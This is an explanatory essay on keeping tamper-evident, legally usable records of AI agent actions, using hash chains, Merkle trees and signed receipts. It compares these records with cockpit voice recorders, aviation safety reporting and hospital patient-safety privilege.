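| Entry | Record | Original hash | Hash if entry 1 becomes 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
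| 1. Policy version retrieved | 12 | 12 | 13 |
| 2. Check that blocked the draft | 5 | 89 | 96 |
| 3. Handler who approved | 40 | 81 | 33 |

After the complaint, the insurer might want the log to show that the agent had retrieved version 13, the current policy. If the insurer changed only the record, an auditor who recalculated the first hash would get 13 instead of the stored 12. If the insurer also corrected that hash, the second hash would no longer match, because changing an early entry alters every later hash.

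But an insurer that controls the whole log can recalculate it in seconds. The new chain, 13, 96, 33, is consistent, so an auditor who sees nothing else can't tell that it is false. The insurer could also delete the third entry. The remaining chain, 12 and 89, has no gap, so the auditor wouldn't know that a handler had approved anything.

Both tricks fail if an outsider already has the latest hash. If the insurer had sent the number 81 to a regulator on the day of the refusal, neither 33 nor 89 would match it. The outsider doesn't need the log and learns nothing about the homeowner from the hash.

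The insurer can still rewrite whatever it has logged since it last sent a hash, so the interval between hashes matters. A nightly hash would have been enough in this case because the homeowner complained seven weeks later, but it wouldn't stop a trader from altering an entry within minutes of a bad trade.

### Proving one entry out of a million

A hash chain is inconvenient if the homeowner's lawyer wants to check only one refusal. To link that entry to the hash the regulator holds, the lawyer would need data for every later entry, perhaps hundreds of thousands.

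A Merkle tree solves this by combining hashes in pairs. The software hashes each entry, then hashes neighbouring pairs of hashes together, and repeats this until one hash remains, called the root. The insurer sends the root to the regulator. To prove that the refusal is in the log, the insurer gives the lawyer the entry and the neighbouring hash at each level. The lawyer combines them in order and checks that the result equals the root.

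Each level halves the number of hashes. Since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, a log of a million entries needs 20 levels, and the proof is 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256. The lawyer sees none of the other 999,999 entries. Web browsers have used the same structure for years to check public logs of the certificates that identify websites.

In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) tested the method on 80 million log entries. A proof that might take 800 megabytes with a hash chain took 3 kilobytes with their tree. One processor core handled 1,750 entries a second, or 10,500 when another machine did the signing. A company that logs a million agent actions a day averages about 12 a second, far below even the slower of those rates.

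Their design also lets a company delete old entries under agreed rules and prove that it deleted nothing else. The insurer could erase a homeowner's medical details when the storage period ends, keep the entry's hash in the tree, and prove that the remaining entries are unchanged. Since the method adds little overhead and allows deletion, overhead can't explain why Nian and colleagues found so few agent-auditing systems with protection against undetected changes to their records.

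### Events that nobody logged

None of these methods can detect an event that the company never logged. A hash shows only that an entry hasn't changed since the company made it, so an entry that was false from the start would also pass the check. If the insurer turns logging off for an hour, the hash tree built at the end of the day is still valid.

Comparing the customer's log with the provider's bill can help detect missing records. A shortfall in the log's total suggests missing entries, but a careful insurer could replace an embarrassing call with an invented one and keep the totals the same. Comparing each call makes this harder. If the provider's records include a call at 10:14 with 18,694 input tokens and 356 output tokens, the false entry needs the same time and text of the same length, which a determined insurer could still produce.

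Signed receipts would close that loophole. With each answer, the provider could return a receipt containing a sequence number and a hash of the request and response. The provider would sign it so that nobody else could forge it. An auditor who found receipts 4,811 and 4,813 would ask for 4,812. An invented entry would have no receipt, and an altered entry wouldn't match its hash. At 100 bytes each, a million receipts take up 100 megabytes, which costs less than one cent a month to store. The provider would need to keep only the latest number for each customer, so receipts are compatible with zero data retention.

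The home insurer reaches the model through a vendor that serves many companies, so the provider's bill mixes the insurer's calls with those of other customers. To separate them, the vendor would have to give each customer its own key or label, and the auditor would have to trust the vendor to apply them correctly. Some mismatches also have innocent causes. Software often repeats a request after a timeout, so the provider may count two calls where the log has one.

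Receipts prove only that a call to one provider took place. They don't cover a claims handler who pastes the file into a personal ChatGPT account, an open model running on the insurer's own machines, or a manager who tells the handler by phone to refuse the claim. Checking the log against the refusal letters would reveal some of these cases, but not what happened in them.

### Can a court reach the customer's copy?

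A US court can order a company to produce relevant records in its "possession, custody, or control". A bank that stores monitoring data in its own cloud account has possession of that data, and encryption wouldn't excuse the bank from producing it, because the bank can decrypt it. A bank that previously had zero data retention and no log of its own will now hold up to 30 days of text that an opponent can demand. If it expects a lawsuit, it must also save the relevant records before they expire. Convective warns customers that their retention policy must cover the encrypted records in their own storage.

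It is less clear whether someone who sues the provider can get the customer's records. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* noted that neither company had addressed the question. US courts disagree about when a company has "control" of records that someone else holds. Some ask whether the company has a legal right to obtain them, while others ask whether it could obtain them in practice.

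OpenAI would have a good argument under either test if the customer holds a necessary key and the contract gives OpenAI no right to the text. The argument is weaker if the customer hasn't turned on its own key, because OpenAI's software can then open the records without further permission. In either case, the index is OpenAI's own document, so a court could order OpenAI to produce it. The opponent could then use it to identify customers with stored records and demand the text from them.

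In Europe, storing records in the customer's account might also trigger the AI Act's requirement that deployers of high-risk systems keep logs "under their control" for at least six months. Suppose a bank uses a model to assess loan applications in 2028 and stores the interactions for 30 days under PSP. A regulator could argue that the bank must keep them five months longer. The bank could reply that these records come from the provider's misuse monitoring, not from the high-risk system, and that it already keeps a separate log of its loan decisions. The reply would be much less convincing if the bank had no such log.

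Customer-held records therefore suit a company that objected only to the provider's copy, but not one that feared its own records.

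## Do limits on how records may be used make operators accept them?

A company that fears its own records might still keep them if the law limited who could use them and for what. American aviation has long offered pilots a bargain of this kind, in which aircraft record the crew but the law restricts who may publish the recordings or use them to punish anyone. Congress later offered hospitals similar protection for reports about medical errors.

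### What the recorders keep

An airliner carries two black boxes. The flight data recorder stores dozens of measurements, such as altitude, airspeed and control positions, for at least 25 hours. The cockpit voice recorder picks up conversation, radio calls, alarms, engine noise and the clicks of switches. It runs whenever the aircraft has power and overwrites its oldest audio when the memory is full. The first models in 1966 held 30 minutes of audio, and the standard later rose to two hours.

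Two hours of cockpit audio is too little if the aircraft keeps flying or nobody cuts the power after landing, because the recorder replaces old audio with new. In July 2017 an Air Canada jet lined up with a taxiway at San Francisco and descended to 100 feet before flying over two waiting aircraft. Later use of the plane recorded over the crew's conversation before the airline realised how serious the incident was. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, says it also lost audio from seven serious runway incidents in 2023 and from the Alaska Airlines flight that lost a door plug in January 2024.

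The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, extended the minimum recording time to 25 hours in its *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026). The rule covers airliners built since 16 May 2025. It will apply to heavier aircraft with fewer than 30 seats built from 2 February 2027, and to lighter ones built from 2 February 2029, if they already need a voice recorder. Congress separately requires airlines to refit their existing fleets by May 2030.

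The longer recorder costs at most about $5,200 more per aircraft, or $6.6 million a year in total. US agencies value preventing a death at more than $13 million, so the rule would pay for itself if it prevented about one death every two years. But the FAA expects this benefit to come through better investigations and the safety changes that follow, which makes it hard to measure.

### Who may use a cockpit recording

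| Who wants it | What US law allows |
|---|---|
| NTSB | Use in investigations; it may publish relevant parts of the transcript but not the audio |
| FAA | Use in investigations, but not to fine pilots or act against their licences |
| Airline | Listening, but not disciplining the crew |
| Someone suing over a crash | The recording only if a judge finds a fair trial requires it |
| Federal criminal investigators | Use in a criminal investigation |

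*49 USC 1114* bans publishing the audio. In lawsuits, under the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation*, the judge first listens to the recording in private and decides whether the transcript gives the party requesting it enough for a fair trial. If it doesn't, the judge can release the recording under an order that limits its use to the case, and must seal it if it becomes evidence. These rules protect the crew's privacy while keeping the evidence available to a bereaved family. The same law keeps the NTSB's accident reports out of damages cases, though the board's factual findings can still be used.

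The recent ban on discipline by airlines comes from U.S. Congress' *Public Law 118–63* (2024), the same law that ordered the longer recordings. The law also requires the FAA to issue a rule by May 2027 against unauthorised disclosure and deliberate erasure.

The ban covers only operators of airliners, so a pilot of a small corporate jet could fly with a 25-hour recorder without the same protection from an employer. The clause sets no penalty for an airline that breaks it. In its 2026 rule, the FAA wrote that operators' use of recordings was beyond its "regulatory reach", so a pilot might have to rely on a union grievance or a court to enforce the ban.

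### Why pilots still object

Thirty-seven commenters on the FAA's proposal raised privacy concerns. Some pilots feared that employers would misinterpret conversations, or that accident investigators would find unrelated mistakes on earlier flights. Others warned that crews might speak less openly, which could cause accidents. The Coalition of Airline Pilots Associations opposed the rule outright because authorities outside aviation might misuse the recordings, while the larger Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA) asked for stronger protection, according to AVweb's *Mixed Reaction To 25-Hour CVR Rule*. The NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, said she didn't understand why the proposal was "so controversial", according to FLYING Magazine's *FAA Proposes Extending Cockpit Voice Recording to 25 Hours*.

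Pilots made these comments before Congress banned discipline based on the recordings, so they can't show whether the ban changed anyone's mind. ALPA (2024) later listed the ban among its victories in the new law, along with the removal of a requirement for cockpit video recorders.

Cameras offer a better test, because the debate continued after the ban. In August 2025 an FAA advisory committee of airlines, manufacturers and unions still opposed requiring them on airliners (Investigative Technologies Aviation Rulemaking Committee, 2025). It argued that early assurances about voice recordings had not lasted, and cited audio leaked after crashes in Colombia, Brazil and France. US limits on the NTSB offer little protection when another country investigates. A working paper attached to the committee's report counted 57 prosecutions of aviation professionals worldwide since 1956, which is fewer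 than one a year, though some ended in prison sentences.

The committee suggested recording the instrument displays and switch positions instead, which would give investigators much of the same information without filming the crew. It also wanted the NTSB to erase a recorder before returning it to its owner.

Yet the same committee backed cameras and audio on commercial helicopters. The benefits it listed included deterring rule-breaking and evaluating pilots, two of the uses that airline pilots fear. Many small helicopters have no recorder at all, so a camera would add more there than on an airliner. But the helicopter group's listed participants came from manufacturers, operators and other companies, while the group that considered airliners included seven people from pilots' organisations. Support for recording may therefore depend as much on who would be recorded as on how the law protects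 the recording.

Airlines, which own the cockpit voice recorders, supported extending recordings to 25 hours. The objections came mainly from the pilots being recorded. A company that wants fewer AI records is often in both positions, because it would own the log and also be the defendant if the log were used in a lawsuit.

Legal limits on how a cockpit recording may be used don't preserve it if nobody stops the recorder from overwriting it. *FAA Issues New Guidance to Prevent CVR Data Loss* (Godlewski, 2026) reports that the missing Alaska Airlines audio prompted the FAA to issue guidance in July 2026 on preserving recordings after an accident.

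### Reports that people choose to make

Mandatory recorders can't show whether protection persuades anyone, because airlines have to install them. Voluntary reports are more informative.

In December 1974 a TWA jet hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had misread the same approach and narrowly avoided the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's crew. The FAA set up a national reporting programme the next year, but pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, began receiving the reports instead.

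NASA removes names from reports to its Aviation Safety Reporting System before sharing them. A pilot who files within ten days of a violation can also avoid a fine or suspension, though the FAA may still record the violation. The immunity doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents, and a pilot with a violation in the previous five years can't use it. The system has received about two million reports.

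Danish air traffic controllers could once be punished for mistakes they reported, and journalists could request the reports. In 2001 a new law made the reports confidential and protected those who filed them from punishment. Peter Majgaard Nørbjerg, of the Danish air traffic service Naviair, wrote that Naviair received 980 reports in the first year, up from 15 the year before. But the law also made failing to report an offence, so the increase can't be credited to protection alone.

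The evidence that protection increases reporting is stronger than the evidence that it saves lives. Flying has become much safer since 1976, but crews also gained better training, more reliable engines and automatic collision warnings, so the increase in reports may not be the reason.

### Hospitals and the patients they injured

The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 lets American hospitals share reports of errors with patient safety organisations, which study them and recommend improvements. Material prepared for this purpose is generally privileged, so an injured patient can't obtain it for a lawsuit. The patient's medical chart and other original records remain available.

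By 2019, 59% of general hospitals worked with a patient safety organisation, and nearly all of those found it valuable, according to the health department's inspector general. Hospitals with more than 50 beds had a reason to do so besides privilege. Health plans sold on the government's insurance exchanges may contract with them only if they work with a patient safety organisation or take an approved alternative step.

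Hospitals and pharmacies have also used the privilege to withhold records. In 2012 an Illinois appeals court let the pharmacy chain Walgreens refuse a state regulator's demand for reports of medication errors by three pharmacists. In Kentucky, the family of a woman who died after surgery sought the hospital's incident report. The state's highest court ruled in *Tibbs v. Bunnell* (2014) that the hospital couldn't use the federal privilege to withhold a report that state rules required it to create.

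Florida's Supreme Court reached a similar result in *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida* (2017). The family of a woman who had suffered severe brain damage wanted the hospital's reports on the incident. Florida's constitution gives patients a right to such records, but the hospital argued that it could withhold them because it had placed them in its protected reporting system. The court ordered disclosure because state law already required the hospital to keep the reports.

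The federal health department had taken the same view in 2016 guidance. A hospital can't make a mandatory record secret by filing it in the protected system. This rule preserves a basic account of the incident for the patient and protects the hospital's later analysis of what went wrong, but it helps patients little where no other law requires a report.

Victims can learn more under aviation's protections than under those for patient safety records. After a crash, an independent agency investigates and publishes its findings, though the cockpit audio stays private. A patient safety organisation doesn't normally publish an account of an individual patient's injury, so the patient may have only the chart and the staff's memories to rely on.

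### Privilege for conversations with AI

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed something like an "AI privilege" in June 2025, while OpenAI was fighting the order to preserve ChatGPT logs. He compared talking to an AI with talking to a lawyer or a doctor. Courts protect only some AI chats, mostly those of people who represent themselves.

People who ask a chatbot about an illness or a divorce have a strong interest in privacy, which a legal privilege for chats could protect. But the same privilege could have hidden the chats in which Krafton's chief executive asked for help avoiding a payment to the former owners of a studio Krafton had bought. OpenAI would also benefit if the privilege let it withhold chats when someone sued it.

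A privilege for conversations with AI could keep evidence of harm out of court, depending on who controls it. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI and relied on his conversations with ChatGPT. His family might be able to waive a privilege that belonged to the user, but if OpenAI could assert it independently, the company might keep the main evidence against it out of court. Medical privilege belongs to the patient, and a doctor can't normally invoke it to defeat the patient's own claim.

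### Protected reports about AI failures

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, proposed in 2020 that organisations collect reports of AI failures and near misses, as aviation does. California has since adopted a narrow protection in SB 53, which exempts developers' reports of critical safety incidents from public-records requests. The state will publish anonymised summaries. The law doesn't give developers immunity for what they report, so someone harmed in an incident could still sue, but might not learn from the state that a report exists.

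Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed a larger concession in her RISE Act of June 2025. The bill would shield AI developers from many lawsuits over errors made when doctors, lawyers and other professionals use their products, though not in cases of recklessness. In return, developers would have to publish technical documentation and keep it current. A patient harmed by a faulty diagnosis could still sue the doctor, but might have no claim against the company that best understood the fault. The published documentation would describe the product in general, so it wouldn't replace a log of the patient's case.

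### Logs that only an investigator can read

Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka, who study robot ethics, proposed an "ethical black box" in 2017 that would continuously record what a robot sensed and decided, so that accident investigators could find out why it acted as it did. All new cars sold in the EU since July 2024 must have a simpler recorder, which stores a few seconds of data around a crash. EU law makes the data available to national authorities for accident research, in a form that doesn't identify the car or its owner.

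Cryptography could restrict an AI log in a similar way. In secret sharing, which Adi Shamir invented in 1979, software divides a decryption key into shares so that one share alone reveals nothing. Suppose the home insurer's key is 42. The software picks a random number, 17, and calculates

*f*(*x*) = 42 + 17*x* (mod 97).

The insurer gets *f*(1) = 59, the regulator gets *f*(2) = 76, and an independent investigator gets *f*(3) = 93. The regulator and investigator can subtract their shares to get 17, then work back to the key, 42. The regulator can't find the key alone, because any key is consistent with 76. Real systems use far larger numbers.

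The insurer couldn't open this log alone, so it couldn't use the log to debug its agent. If it kept a readable copy for debugging, the homeowner's lawyer could demand that copy. Encryption also wouldn't stop a court from ordering two holders of key shares to combine them, so the insurer would still need a legal limit on how others could use the decrypted log. And if only investigators could see the log, a homeowner whose case they declined to investigate couldn't use it.

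### Who gains from a sealed log?

This table uses the invented figures from the insurer's earlier calculation to show how much depends on the terms of the protection. It assumes that the insurer can read the log and use it to correct its agent.

| Thousands of dollars a year | Insurer | Homeowners |
|---|---|---|
| No log | 0 | 0 |
| Both sides can use the log in court | −40 | +236 |
| Neither side can use it in court | 0 | +140 |
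| Only the insurer can choose to use it | +80 | +140 |

With an open log, homeowners gain $200,000 in avoided water damage and $96,000 in compensation, but bear a $60,000 risk from breaches. If the log is sealed, homeowners lose the compensation and the insurer loses the $80,000 it saves by using the log to defend itself in disputes, so the insurer only breaks even. Only the one-sided rule, which lets the insurer reveal helpful entries and hide damaging ones, gives it a clear reason to keep the log.

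For homeowners, a sealed log is better than no log but worse than an open log required by law. This comparison assumes the insurer repairs the fault. If the insurer ignores the log, homeowners lose the $200,000 benefit but still bear the $60,000 breach risk. A privilege that removes the threat of a lawsuit may also reduce the pressure to make the repair.

### Cheaper insurance

The insurer would also keep an open log if doing so cut its own liability premium by more than $40,000 a year, or 8% if the premium is $500,000.

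There is only slight evidence from aviation that such discounts are available. A working paper attached to the Investigative Technologies Aviation Rulemaking Committee's report describes initial conversations in which insurers indicated that flight recorders might lower premiums if the recorders could reasonably be expected to reduce accidents, but it gives no figures. The paper also notes that recorded data can prove that an operator broke the rules, which could make a claim more expensive.

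AI insurers have begun to set terms that depend on records. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which launched in July 2025, links its cover to a standard, AIUC-1, that includes logging a model's activity for incident investigations. Armilla, which began selling AI liability cover through Lloyd's of London in 2025, insures against a system performing worse than expected. A customer would struggle to prove such a decline without records of how the system performed before and after.

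Other insurers are withdrawing cover for AI losses. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for losses from generative AI. A company whose policy excludes those losses does not get a lower premium for logging them. Even where an insurer offers cover and requires logging, the requirement does not show whether its customers keep more records or have fewer accidents.

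### Conditions in public contracts

Governments can require suppliers to provide records without giving those suppliers immunity. The White House budget office's memorandum M-25-22, issued in April 2025, directs federal agencies to write AI contracts that let them monitor a system's performance and risks. A later memorandum on language models, M-26-04 of December 2025, calls for documents such as model cards, which describe a model's abilities and limits, and for a way to report bad outputs. Neither memorandum imposes a general duty to keep every prompt and answer.

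European public buyers can use model contract clauses, updated by an EU-supported group in March 2025, that include logging duties for suppliers of high-risk systems. A city that buys a tool for assessing benefit claims could use them to demand logs before the AI Act's own duties begin. The clauses are voluntary, however, and the city would still have to check that the supplier keeps the logs.

A contract condition works best on companies that need the customer. A vendor that earns half its income from public agencies will probably build the required log, and may then offer it to private customers because maintaining two versions costs more. But a vendor with few public customers could decline to bid. Conditions in public contracts also don't affect the home insurer in the example unless its vendor sells to governments too.
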